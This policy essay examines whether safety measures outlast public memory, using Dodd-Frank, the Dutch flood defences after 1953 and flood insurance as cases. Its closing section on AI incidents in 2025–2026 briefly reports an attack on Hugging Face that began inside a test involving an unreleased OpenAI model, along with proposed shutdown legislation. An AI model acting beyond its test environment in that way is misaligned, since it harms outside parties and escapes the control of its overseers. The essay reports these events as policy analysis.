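The main American law passed after the 2008 financial crisis was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, reports that much of it had weakened within eight years. The act required regulators to limit pay schemes that encourage bankers to take risks, but they had not adopted a rule to do so. They had also loosened the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest supervision until 2018, when Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion.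 Coffee still considers the remaining rules clearly better than those before the crisis.

The loosening has continued since. In November 2025 federal regulators eased a capital requirement for the largest banks.

Olson's logic alone can't explain why some laws last so much longer than others. The public was no better organised in the 1930s, yet the laws that followed the 1929 crash survived largely untouched for about fifty years. One of them was the Glass-Steagall Act, which kept ordinary banks out of the business of issuing securities. Coffee suggests that the earlier crash had more vivid villains, and that banks in 2010 could promise easier credit if the rules were removed. Both explanations are plausible, but Coffee proposed them after the fact, and two crises are too few to test them.

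Europe tightened financial regulation less than the United States did after 2008, but it had also undone far less of that work by 2018. Coffee thinks this is because no single party can take control of the European Union, so lobbyists can't get everything they want from one election. The U.S. offshore rules fit this explanation well, since they have changed direction with nearly every change of president.

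California's laws only partly fit the theory. Hospitals are an organised industry, and they won repeated delays. But nurses' unions opposed the delays, so the public's side also had an organised group that kept paying attention. The Field Act may have survived partly because no private industry has a large stake in weak school buildings.

### Learning, or just activity?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies why some disasters change policy and others don't. His book *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls these "focusing events", sudden calamities that make the public and policymakers notice a problem and often press for solutions.

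Policymakers can pass a law after a disaster without learning from it. Reiners (2007), in *Review of Lessons of Disaster*, explains that Birkland's later book distinguishes policy change from learning, in which policymakers take in new information. Leaders are under pressure to act after a disaster, and a reorganisation or new programme shows that they have acted, whether or not it addresses the cause.

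The well control rule looks like learning, because investigators found that the rig's blowout preventer was a main contributor to the explosion, and the rule changed how companies must design and test these devices. Breaking up the old agency is harder to classify. If the investigators were right about its conflicting duties, the breakup was also learning, and the 2026 merger discards what was learned. But the breakup was mostly activity if the Interior Department is right that the agency's structure had little to do with the disaster.

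A city counted as having a programme if it sent warning letters about masonry buildings, but 87% of the buildings stayed as dangerous as before.

Learning can also come long after the event, as it did in Los Angeles. Birkland notes in *Lessons of Disaster* that earthquake professionals know about dangers outside California that the public in those places barely notices. These professionals keep working between disasters. Lucy Jones, for example, sat on the Seismic Safety Commission when it published its 2006 masonry figures, nine years before the Los Angeles ordinance.

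### Were the rules written too quickly?

Some changes that weaken a law may be sensible corrections. Lawmakers who write rules within months of a crisis will make mistakes, and they can fix them only by changing the law. Romano's *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* traces the high cost of implementing Dodd-Frank to the politics that produced it. Fortune's *What Dodd-Frank left unfinished in financial reform* (2015) says major provisions never had proper public hearings. In the 1930s, by contrast, Congress passed six financial laws over seven years and watched the results of each before writing the next, which may be another reason those laws lasted.

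Coffee accepts part of this. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, a 2002 law led to an audit requirement that cost small companies too much, and Coffee thinks regulators and Congress were right to cut it back. Coffee also thinks the $50 billion threshold for banks was probably too low, but that $250 billion may be too high. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $209 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the looser approach after 2018 had hindered effective supervision.

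The well control rule took six years to write, so haste is a poor explanation for the changes to it. The oil industry argued for them on technical grounds. In Ocean News' *NOIA Welcomes Final Well Control Rule*, a trade association argued that flaws in the 2016 version made operations less safe. Some of the revisions may well have fixed such flaws. The Interior Department checked the revisions against 424 recommendations from investigations of the spill and said that no revision contradicted any of them.

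Other changes look more like opposing sides reversing each other's decisions. The 2019 version gave companies 120 days to start investigating a failed blowout preventer. The 2023 version cut that to 90, and the February 2026 proposal would restore 120. The Federal Register (2026) estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry about $434,000 over ten years, a trivial amount for offshore drilling. If new evidence about how long an investigation needs had prompted each revision, the number would probably have settled by now.

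One way to tell whether a change fixes a safety law or weakens it is to look at who wanted the change and whether they had learned anything new. Hospital extensions partly pass this test. Many small hospitals can't afford the work, but the hospitals seeking delays in 2024 had known about the requirement for thirty years.

### Do laws last longer than insurance?

The text of these laws has lasted much longer than the extra flood insurance people buy after a flood, most or all of which is gone within three to nine years. California has repealed none of the five earthquake laws described here. Even the fastest legislative rollback, which raised the threshold for banks, came eight years after Dodd-Frank.

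Unlike insurance, compulsory retrofits start slowly and build up as memories of the disaster fade. Between 2000 and 2006, for example, the share of masonry buildings that owners had dealt with rose from just over half to 70%. Since a strengthened wall stays strong, weakening the law later can stop further progress but can't easily undo the work. Bank rules and safety inspections, by contrast, protect people only while the law is in place and enforced. A bank, for example, can take on more risk soon after a rule changes.

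This comparison is much weaker evidence than the insurance studies, because it covers only famous laws. A law that lawmakers gut within two years rarely becomes famous, and a disaster that leads to no law leaves none to track. Gallagher's average includes every community the study counted as flooded, whether or not anyone there bought insurance. An equivalent study of laws would start with all disasters above a certain size, record every safety bill introduced in the next two years, and track each one for twenty years.

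California is also an unusually favourable place to look for lasting safety laws, because the San Fernando, Loma Prieta and Northridge earthquakes each reminded legislators why the earlier laws existed. Even if safety laws do last, perhaps few disasters lead to one. For example, if one disaster in five led to a safety law and four in five of those laws survived for twenty years, only 16 disasters in 100 would lead to a law that lasted that long.

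## Why did the Dutch response to the 1953 flood last?

The Netherlands has had no deadly sea flood since 1953, while California has had repeated earthquakes. Yet the Dutch finished the main defences they planned after that flood and are still strengthening their dikes.

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm drove the North Sea against the dikes of the south-western Netherlands during a spring tide. The flood killed 1,836 people and left 72,000 homeless, according to Canon van Nederland's *The great flood*. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig reports 67 dike breaks and 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage. Estimates of the flooded area range from 150,000 to 200,000 hectares.

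### Plans from before the flood

Dutch engineers knew before 1953 that such a flood was possible. They had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record at each site. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder used 50 years of tide records to show that higher floods become steadily rarer, with no sign of an upper limit. A government committee appointed in 1940 also concluded that flood heights had no practical limit. But according to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, engineers in 1953 were still strengthening dikes mainly from practical experience, without aiming for a specified level of safety.

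Johan van Veen, an engineer at the state public works agency Rijkswaterstaat, had spent years studying how to dam the estuaries in the south-west. He finished a report on this days before the flood. Within three weeks of the disaster, the government appointed a group of experts, the Delta Commission, and van Veen became its secretary.

About a year later, the commission advised closing four of the six sea arms, the wide inlets between the islands. It recommended higher dikes along the other two because ships still had to reach Rotterdam and Antwerp. Repair crews had already closed the broken dikes, which took nine months (Gerritsen, 2005, *What happened in 1953?*).

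Van Veen's earlier work probably mattered a great deal. Among Gulf Coast residents, worry about hurricanes fell within two years of Katrina. If Dutch worry about floods had faded as quickly, a commission that started from nothing might have delivered its plan to a public that was no longer worried. Instead, work on the first storm barrier, on the Hollandse IJssel river, began in 1954, four years before parliament's main law on the programme took effect.

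### How high should a dike be?

In October 1953, the director of the hydraulic laboratory in Delft put this question to the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, where van Dantzig worked. The mathematicians had a provisional answer by December.

Higher dikes cost more to build but make floods rarer. Van Dantzig looked for the height that minimized the total of building costs and expected flood damage.

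Suppose a ring of dikes surrounds an area of low land. Each year there is a probability P that the sea will rise above the dikes and cause damage V. Wemelsfelder's records suggest that this probability falls by the same proportion with every extra metre of height. After the builders raise the dikes by X metres, it is Pe^(−aX), where a measures how quickly it falls. The expected damage is then Pe^(−aX)V a year, and covering it for ever at an interest rate of r would take a fund of Pe^(−aX)V/r today. If each extra metre costs k, then

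total cost = kX + (PV/r)e^(−aX)

This leaves out the fixed cost of starting work, which is the same whatever the height. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

k = (aPV/r)e^(−aX)

X = (1/a) ln(aPV/(rk))

For the centre of Holland, van Dantzig used P = 0.0038, a = 2.6 per metre, V = 10 billion guilders and k = 42 million guilders per metre. His r of 2% a year is the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth, because the property at risk also becomes more valuable over time. These values give

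X = (1/2.6) ln(117.6) = 1.83 metres

The existing dikes could withstand a sea level of 4.25 metres, but they should be able to withstand about 6.1 metres. The table shows how the costs, in millions of guilders, change with height.

| Dikes raised by | Yearly chance of a flood | Building cost | Fund for future damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 in 263 | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 1 m | 1 in 3,500 | 42 | 141 | 183 |
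| 1.83 m | 1 in 31,000 | 77 | 16 | 93 |
| 3 m | 1 in 640,000 | 126 | 1 | 127 |

The 117.6 in the calculation is the ratio of benefit to cost for the first small increase in height. Raising the dikes by one centimetre costs 420,000 guilders and at first prevents damage worth almost 118 times as much. The ratio falls by a factor of 13.5 with each further metre and reaches 1 at 1.83 metres.

Van Dantzig knew most of these values only roughly, so he chose the most pessimistic plausible figure for each. After allowing for sinking land and deaths, he got 6.73 metres. He considered that too pessimistic and thought roughly 6 metres was safe enough.

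Because of the logarithm, even large errors in V have little effect on the answer. Van Dantzig doubled the damage to allow for lives and other losses that are hard to price, which added only 27 centimetres. He calculated that for the 1953 flood this would value each life at about 100,000 guilders, but 1.5 billion guilders divided by 1,800 deaths is more than 800,000. He thought the responsible authorities, rather than scientists, should choose the factor.

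The Delta Commission chose a lower level than van Dantzig's, basing the defences of central Holland on a sea level of 5 metres at Hook of Holland. According to his tide statistics, the sea has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching that level in any year.

A dike gives less protection over time. Van Dantzig estimated that dikes sink by about 70 centimetres a century relative to the sea. With a = 2.6, that makes a flood six times as likely after 100 years. If the property behind the dike also grows in value by 2% a year, the expected yearly damage doubles about every 18 years.

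Van Dantzig planned for crews to restore the dikes' lost height periodically, for example every 75 years. The economist Carel Eijgenraam calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, because it returns the dike to the same flood probability each time. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam (2009) argues that the measure that matters in a growing economy is the expected yearly loss. To keep that loss within limits, each round of work has to make floods rarer than the last.

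### Forty years of building

The Delta Act came into force in May 1958 and committed the state to closing the sea arms and strengthening the coast. The Hollandse IJssel barrier went into service the same year. By 1971 engineers had closed three of the four sea arms, leaving only the largest, the Eastern Scheldt, which they planned to dam by 1978.

A solid dam would have turned the Eastern Scheldt from a tidal estuary into a lake and destroyed its oyster and mussel beds. Fishers and conservationists campaigned against the dam, although builders had already completed several kilometres of it. Many opponents wanted higher dikes around the estuary instead. In 1974 the cabinet proposed a compromise, a barrier with gates that stay open in normal weather and close during storms. The barrier opened in 1986, eight years after the dam was due and at a much higher cost.

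This was the programme's hardest political test, and it came two decades after the flood. The delay left people around the estuary with weaker protection for eight years. But the argument was mostly about how to protect them, and the government abandoned the dam while keeping the same level of safety.

The last major part, the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, opened in 1997. Its two huge floating gates can swing shut across the shipping channel. The Delta Works cost well under 1% of national income a year over about four decades.

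### The rivers had to wait

The Dutch response was much weaker along the rivers. Work on the river dikes fell decades behind, partly because residents fought plans to demolish old houses and cut into the riverside landscape. In 1977 a government commission recommended a lower safety standard for these dikes so that the work would do less damage to the houses and landscape.

In December 1993 the Meuse flooded parts of the southern province of Limburg. Just over a year later, high water threatened the dikes along the Meuse and the branches of the Rhine, and about 250,000 people left their homes. The main dikes held, but parliament quickly passed an emergency law to speed up work on the dikes, and crews finished most of it by about 2000. In 1996 another law set safety standards for the country's main flood defences and required regular inspections.

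So memories of 1953 and a strong national tradition of water management were not enough to get the river dikes strengthened. That took another scare, as it often does elsewhere. The coast had a law, a list of works and a government department to build them, while the rivers had no equivalent until 1995. That difference may explain much of the gap between coast and rivers, though the 1953 flood also came from the sea, which gave people less reason to worry about rivers.

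### Standards, inspections and money

Today 21 regional water boards look after most of the main defences, and Rijkswaterstaat the rest, including the storm barriers. The boards are elected public bodies, some with roots in the Middle Ages. They collect their own taxes, so they don't have to compete with schools and hospitals for money from a general budget.

Since 2017 the legal standards have set a maximum flood probability for each stretch of dike. By 2050, nobody behind the main defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, according to the Delta Programme, the national plan for flood safety and fresh water. The standards are stricter where a flood could kill many people or cause great economic damage. They also allow for expected growth in population and wealth up to 2050, which partly answers Eijgenraam's criticism.

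Managers must inspect the flood defences at least every 12 years, and the government must review the standards just as often. Each stretch has a warning level and a lower limit. The warning level gives managers time to plan repairs before a dike reaches the limit. The Unie van Waterschappen, the water boards' association, points out that a dike that fails to meet the warning level isn't immediately unsafe.

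The Delta Programme began in 2010. In 2012, a new Delta Act gave it a permanent commissioner, who proposes measures each year, and the Delta Fund, which reserves money for them. A committee on sea-level rise had recommended these arrangements in 2008, so they didn't depend on public alarm after a Dutch flood. The fund has €2.1 billion for each of 2026 and 2027, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Each year's amount is about 0.2% of national income.

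### Falling behind, or aiming higher?

By the end of 2022, managers had inspected all 237 stretches under the new standards. Of these, 28% passed and 10% missed the warning level but met the lower limit. The other 62% missed both, the minister told parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2023).

The standards became stricter in many places in 2017 and describe the protection needed in 2050. A whole stretch can also fail them because of one weak spot, so the 62% figure doesn't mean that the Dutch let that share of their defences decay. By 2020, about 78% of people behind the dikes already had the basic protection planned for 2050.

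The pattern along the coast and rivers also fits the history. Most stretches along the Meuse in Brabant and Gelderland were in the worst category, as were many along the branches of the Rhine. An earlier programme had given the rivers more room to lower water levels, but newer research showed that many dikes were too weak. The North Sea dunes passed almost everywhere, helped by yearly deposits of sand. In Zeeland, the province at the centre of the 1953 disaster, the local water board rejected 114 of its 425 kilometres of defences, according to a written question in the Tweede Kamer.

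Progress on the upgrades has been slow. In January 2026 the minister reported that 230 of the 1,400 kilometres of dike that need strengthening now met the standard, after ten years of joint work by the state and the water boards (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein* (2026)). That is 23 kilometres a year, and finishing by 2050 would take about 49. The government had told the Tweede Kamer that the upgrades were generally on schedule. The pace could rise, since large projects spend their first years in planning, but the minister also admitted that the programme was missing some milestones.

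The cost of the upgrades is rising faster than inflation. In 2014 the government expected them to cost between €8.5 billion and €13.8 billion. By 2023 the average estimate was about €24 billion, ranging from €15.7 billion to €32.9 billion. The state and the water boards together pay €450 million a year, split equally, which would total only about €12.6 billion by 2050. The Delta Programme estimates that the costs of all its work, including fresh water, will exceed its budget by about €9 billion from 2015 to 2050.

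The ministry also plans to relax the standards for some dikes. On one stretch on the island of Terschelling, the permitted yearly chance of a flood would rise from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100. The minister says that earlier studies underestimated how many people could leave in time, and that newer flood simulations predict fewer deaths in some areas. The limit on each person's risk of death stays the same. The ministry also has a financial motive, because unnecessary work on one dike uses up money that could be spent on another that needs it. Still, the change looks more like a correction than a sign that people have forgotten the danger, because it follows new evidence and the water boards concerned accept the method.

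The older works will also need replacing. The storm barriers will reach the end of their lives in the second half of this century, according to Deltaprogramma's *Van maakbaar naar weerbaar* (2026). In September 2026 the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, said preparations to replace the Maeslant barrier should start now, because the climate is changing faster than planners expected (Deltaprogramma, *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen*, 2026).

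Verdaas also wants the country to at least double its water spending. It now spends about 1% of national income, or just over €11 billion a year, on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). The next few budgets will be a good test of the Dutch system, because nearly everyone who will vote on them is too young to remember 1953.

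### The same flood in England

The storm also killed more than 300 people in England, according to SurgeWatch's *Wallets open Dikes closed* (2018). The British review led mainly to a storm tide warning service and, much later, the Thames Barrier, which protects London (Hall 2013, in *The North Sea Flood of 1953*).

A government committee recommended a barrier in 1954, but large ships still had to reach London's docks, and officials argued for years over designs that would leave the ships enough room. The problem became easier as the docks moved downriver. Parliament approved the barrier in 1972, and it was ready for use in 1982 and officially opened in 1984.

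The Dutch had closed most of their sea arms by 1971, before Britain had started work on the Thames Barrier. Their Eastern Scheldt barrier came later, opening two years after the Thames Barrier.

Britain's experience shows that a country can build a major defence long after the flood that prompted it. Its flood warning service has lasted for seven decades, although protection that has to be continually renewed usually fades. The service is now part of the national system for severe weather warnings. It is cheap to run, and it is used every winter when there are storms.

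### Which explanation fits?

People who write about lasting protection often choose the Dutch case because it succeeded, so it is easy to credit that success to anything distinctive about the Netherlands. The same storm hit Belgium, which adopted its main flood protection plan for the Scheldt only after another flood in 1976. New Orleans is also low-lying, but its levees were still unfinished 40 years after Hurricane Betsy.

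The most obvious explanation is that the Dutch have so much to lose. About 9 million people live in areas that could flood, and those areas produce about 70% of national income. Downs's cycle of fading interest applies mainly to problems that hurt only a minority, so it fits the Netherlands less well. In January 2025 the government was still telling the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, that its policy was meant to prevent catastrophes like the one in 1953. But the stakes were already high when Wemelsfelder published his warning in 1939, and that wasn't enough to get the river dikes strengthened before 1995. High stakes may therefore help a response last once it has begun but not be enough to start one.

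The water boards also help explain why the response lasted. They have a steady income and staff whose job is to look after dikes, even in years when nobody else is thinking about them. But the boards can't be the whole explanation, because more than 2,000 of them already existed in 1953. Many were too small to pay for strong dikes, and they became much more capable after the government merged them.

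Much of the protection outlasted the public's alarm because it came from works that only had to be built once, such as dams across sea arms. But that can't explain why the Dutch kept building for 40 years, since New Orleans had also planned physical works. The Dutch programme was backed by a law and had a department with a list of projects to finish. It also delivered protection in stages, so several estuaries would have stayed closed even if a government had stopped the work halfway.

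Dedicated money may matter more for future flood protection than it did for the original works. The present Delta Fund dates from 2012, 15 years after the Maeslant barrier opened. The fund should make cuts harder, since a government would have to divert money from a stated purpose. But it is already too small for its task, and the minister described it as "under pressure" in the letter published by the Tweede Kamer. The foresight firm Envisioning argues that such a fund and an independent commissioner are the hardest parts of the Dutch system to copy, because a legislature has to give up some of its yearly control over spending.

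Unlike all of these, regular inspections reveal when protection has become inadequate. A homeowner who drops flood insurance gets no notice that the house is now underprotected. When a Dutch dike falls below its standard, an inspector records the shortfall, the minister reports it to parliament, and the law sets a date for fixing it. The 2023 results caused embarrassment and a large bill without a deadly flood. The dikes will be strengthened by 2050 only if parliament finds the money.

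## What keeps protection in place after memory fades?

The Dutch built up their flood institutions over centuries, and few countries could copy them quickly. Simpler measures can also keep protection in place after people stop worrying. Governments can make insurance compulsory, insurers can sell policies that run for many years, and officials can describe the risk in ways that are harder to ignore. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from flood insurance.

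### Compulsory insurance

American flood insurance was voluntary for its first five years. In 1973 Congress made it compulsory for floodplain homes with federally backed mortgages, for as long as the loan lasts. According to GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2021), the lender must tell the owner if a policy lapses, and if the owner hasn't bought another within 45 days, the lender buys one and charges the owner for it. Since 2016, lenders have also had to collect premiums with the mortgage payments on most new loans. An owner who has stopped thinking about floods should therefore stay insured, provided the lender keeps track of the policy.

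Lenders have had to replace lapsed policies only since 1994, when Congress tightened the rule after severe floods in the Midwest. Before that, compliance could be very poor. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (1990) found that 79% of the Texas properties that needed insurance had none, as did 22% of those in Maine.

Nobody knows the current compliance rate, because no database combines mortgages, insurance policies and flood maps. The RAND Corporation estimated that 75% to 80% of owners nationwide complied in 2003, but only 45% to 50% in the Northeast and Midwest. Other estimates range from 70% in New York City in 2016 to 90% in a ten-state sample with many new coastal homes. GAO warns against comparing these figures, since the methods differ. Even the lowest estimates are well above the share of all flood-exposed properties that are insured, which is under a third.

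The rule also seems to make coverage last. GAO found that 72% of floodplain homes whose buyers took out a federal flood policy in 2014 still had one at the end of 2019. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that only 29% to 38% of new policies were still in force after five years. Part of the gap comes from the method, because GAO counts a home as insured if its owner sells it and the next owner buys a policy. But this continuity is also an advantage of the rule, since each new buyer with a federally backed mortgage must have coverage too.

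The duty ends when the owner pays off the loan, and people who buy with cash never have it. Of the 28% of homes that lost their federal policy, some may no longer have had a mortgage, and others may have been covered by private insurers instead. FEMA doesn't record which insured homes have mortgages, so its data can't show how many owners broke the rule. GAO's 2002 audit, *Flood Insurance*, found no sign of a major problem when lenders issue loans, which suggests most breaches happen later.

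Enforcement of the flood insurance requirement is light. From 2016 to 2020, regulators supervised about 6,100 lenders and fined them 96 times. The fines totaled almost $25 million, but one was $18 million and the rest averaged about $70,000. *Long-Term Property Insurance* (Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2010) adds that banks often sell their mortgages to institutions in parts of the country where people know little about floods. After a flood in northern Vermont in 1998, FEMA found that 84% of the affected homeowners in the floodplain had no insurance, although the law required 45% of them to have it.

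### Policies that run for many years

Longer policies would also give owners fewer chances to drop their insurance. If 15% of owners dropped their policy at each renewal, about 5% of the original buyers would stay insured for 20 years under annual policies, which come up for renewal 19 times in that period. Under five-year policies, which come up for renewal three times, 61% would stay insured. This comparison overstates the benefit of longer policies if people drop insurance because their worry has faded. Worry fades more in five years than in one, so a longer policy would then mostly delay the lapse.

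Jaffee and colleagues propose flood insurance policies that last 5, 10 or even 20 years and stay with the house, so that a buyer takes over the seller's policy at the same price. This would keep coverage from falling when houses are sold.

They show how to price such a policy with a two-year example. A disaster would cost 100, and its chance in the first year is 20%. In the second year the chance will be either 10% or 30%, and experts currently think there is a 40% probability that it will be the lower figure. An insurer that charges only for expected losses would sell one-year policies for 20 in the first year and then for either 10 or 30. For a two-year policy at a fixed price, it would charge

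½ × (20 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30) = 21 a year

If the risk turns out to be low, the customer will want to leave and buy a one-year policy for 10. If it is high, the customer will stay, and the insurer will collect 21 for cover that costs it 30. Without a cancellation fee, the insurer would lose an average of 4.4 per customer. Jaffee and colleagues therefore add a fee of 21 − 10 = 11, which removes any gain from switching.

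A long policy could also encourage owners to strengthen their houses. In the same example, suppose spending 15 on the house would reduce the damage from a disaster by 45. This would cut the expected premium by 9 in the first year and 9.9 in the second. Owners who look only one year ahead would not spend the 15, but a two-year policy combined with a loan would let them spread the cost and collect both years' savings.

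Insurers rarely offer multi-year policies for property. *Single-Year and Multi-year Insurance Policies in a Competitive Market* (Kleindorfer, Kunreuther and Ou-Yang, 2012) identifies the main difference from annual policies: an insurer can cancel an annual policy or change its price after a year, but can't do this with a multi-year one. In Florida, the average home insurance premium rose from $723 at the start of 2002 to $1,465 in early 2007, after two years of violent hurricanes. A company that had sold ten-year policies at 2002 prices would have had to keep honouring them. Climate change makes the risk 20 years ahead hard to estimate, and insurers may need to hold more capital to cover that uncertainty. State regulators also often hold prices in dangerous areas below what it costs to provide the cover.

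For these reasons, Jaffee and colleagues want the federal flood programme to go first, since it sets its own prices and can borrow from the Treasury. They point to US mortgages, which usually ran for one to four years until the 1930s, when federal agencies introduced long-term loans. Private companies later followed. The comparison is imperfect because a mortgage lender can recover much of its money by selling the house, while an insurer may have to pay the full cost of rebuilding it.

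### Would people buy them?

In experiments, people prefer longer insurance policies. *Demand for fixed-price multi-year contracts* (2015), by Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, describes an online game with real money in which players could insure a property against hurricanes. When both kinds of policy cost no more than the expected loss, more than five times as many people chose a two-period policy as a one-period policy. Demand stayed high when the longer policy cost 5% or 10% extra.

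Dudek, Ulm and Noy (2021), in *Demand for Multi-Year Catastrophe Insurance Contracts*, gave 413 people in New Zealand and Australia a similar choice. Each played six two-year rounds, with a 10% chance every year of a disaster that would destroy half their house's value. They chose the two-year policy in 44% of rounds and two annual policies in 26%. They insured only one year in 12% of rounds and neither year in 18%. Everyone could buy either kind of policy, so the results don't show how many of the people who chose two-year cover would have gone uninsured if only annual policies had been available.

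Some participants were charged only 40% of the fair price, but they bought hardly any more insurance than the others. This is hard to reconcile with the American flood programme, where thousands of owners dropped their policies when premiums rose. People may care less about prices in a game than when they are spending their own money, so the preference for longer policies might also be weaker in real life. It might be weaker still for a twenty-year policy, which is a much bigger commitment than a two-year one.

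### Stating the risk over 30 years

A 1% yearly chance of a flood is small enough for many people to ignore. "Broad bracketing" means stating the chance over a longer period instead. If the risk is the same every year and one flood doesn't affect the chance of the next, a house has a 0.99^30, or 74%, chance of getting through 30 years without a flood. The chance of at least one flood is

1 − 0.99^30 = 26%

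Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther tested the effect of this wording in six online experiments with about 9,850 people in total. In the basic version, players started with $95, and one in a hundred played for real money. In each of 15 rounds, they could pay 45 cents or take a 1% chance of losing $45. Some read that the chance was 1% per round, and others read that it was 26% over 30 rounds.

In three of the experiments, the 26% figure raised the share of people who bought protection in the first round by 12 to 15 percentage points. In a fourth, with people from flood-prone American counties, the increase was only about 6 points. Even with the yearly figure, 72% of that group bought insurance, so fewer people were left to persuade.

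The effect mostly lasted through repeated rounds in which no loss occurred. In the first experiment, the share who bought protection fell by about one percentage point per round whichever figure people had seen, so the wording raised the level of protection but didn't slow its decline.

In the flood-prone group, the effect disappeared in the round after a flood, when many insured people dropped their policies, but it returned later. Stating the risk as 5% over five years worked about as well as stating it as 26% over 30 years. But some people who saw the five-year figure stopped buying insurance right after the fifth round, apparently because they thought the danger had passed.

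Part of the effect may come from people misjudging the yearly risk. Participants who saw both the 1-year and 30-year figures bought insurance about 3 percentage points more often than those who saw only the 1-year figure, and about 2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure. Showing both seems fairer, even if it persuades fewer people than the 30-year figure alone.

A game of fifteen rounds is weak evidence about what happens over fifteen years, because in that time a homeowner can forget the 30-year figure of 26% as well as the last flood. To test the wording, the flood programme could print the 30-year figure on a random half of its renewal notices for several years and count how many owners in each half renew.

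### Automatic renewal

If owners let policies lapse through inattention, renewing them automatically unless the owner objects should help. The evidence is indirect. Participants in Dudek and colleagues' experiment tended to repeat their previous choice, which could mean that they stuck with whatever they had or that their preferences were stable.

Automatic renewal could also leave people with an outdated policy. In the same experiment, each house had a 50% chance of gaining 10% in value after the first year. Holders of annual policies had to pay a small fee to find out and update their cover, while the two-year policy covered any increase automatically. Depending on the round, 34% to 55% of those who bought annual cover for the second year skipped the update, so they risked being underinsured.

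The closest real example of automatic renewal is the American system in which lenders collect insurance premiums and replace lapsed policies. But the law also requires these borrowers to be insured, so the effect of automatic renewal alone can't be determined from the system's results. GAO reports that FEMA has also begun writing to people who received disaster aid to encourage them to stay insured after their group policy expires. Households still have to make that decision themselves, and after Hurricane Sandy most people whose group policies expired dropped their cover.

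### Who has to decide again?

The table runs roughly from protection that people must renew most often to protection they can leave alone the longest.

| Form of protection | Who must act again | How often | Cost | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual flood policy | The household | Every year | About $600 a year in 2010 | Cover ends |
| Federal health preparedness grants | Congress | Every year | $735 million in 2025 | Funding ends |
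| Compulsory flood insurance | The lender, supervised by regulators | Whenever a policy lapses, until the loan ends | The premium, plus the cost of checking | Owners can go uninsured |
| Multi-year flood policy (proposed) | The owner | Every 5 to 20 years | The premium, plus a fee for leaving early | Cover ends when the term does |
| Dutch dike | Inspectors and engineers | Inspection at least every 12 years | €450 million a year for the current upgrades | The dike slowly becomes less safe |
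| House bolted to its foundation | Usually nobody | Rarely | About $3,000 once | The bolts stay |

Protection that is hard to end can also be hard to correct. The American flood insurance requirement has lasted more than fifty years, but it depends on maps that are often out of date and may leave out flooding from heavy rain. As a result, it can require some owners to buy insurance while exempting others at greater risk. In 2021 GAO asked Congress to consider a review of which homes the rule should cover. FEMA sent Congress recommendations in April 2024, but by February 2026 Congress had not acted on GAO's request.

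Long contracts have the same drawback on a smaller scale. In Jaffee and colleagues' example, a customer whose risk turns out to be low must either pay 21 for cover worth 10 or pay 11 to leave. Building the wrong structure can be a nearly permanent mistake. The Dutch avoided one at the Eastern Scheldt by changing the plan before they finished the dam.

Governments can reduce this problem by setting a date to review the protection rather than a date for it to expire, as the Dutch do with their flood standards.

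## What followed the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026?

By early December 2026, the American response to that year's AI incidents consisted mostly of company policies, a voluntary agreement with the White House and bills that Congress hadn't passed. Most of this protection will last only as long as the president or the companies choose to keep it.

### Incidents that drew little reaction

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. The news made front pages. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published in August 2026, recounts that officials in Washington showed little urgency less than a month later. The biggest response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and by the new year the incident was "all but forgotten".

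Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records. The details came from little-known security firms, and the breach drew even less attention than the espionage campaign. Too few people noticed it for protective behavior to spike and then fade.

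This is one commentator's impression, in an essay arguing that policymakers had missed a series of warnings. The essay gives no counts of news stories or searches and doesn't cover how the Mexican government responded.

### Congress after the July disclosure

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, 2026. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

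The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It covers only systems offered to outside users, and only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill came only two days after the disclosure, so the sponsors may have drafted much of it earlier. A shutdown power could help in other incidents, but in this form the bill looks more like what Birkland calls activity than learning from the attack.

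On August 3 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all data about the incident. By then Anthropic had searched its records and found three similar but less serious cases. Meta disclosed another on August 6.

A month later, on September 4, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that no congressional committee seemed to be preparing a hearing, although several members had called for one and 20 representatives had signed a letter to the Speaker. A congressional aide said the requests had vanished "into the August recess void".

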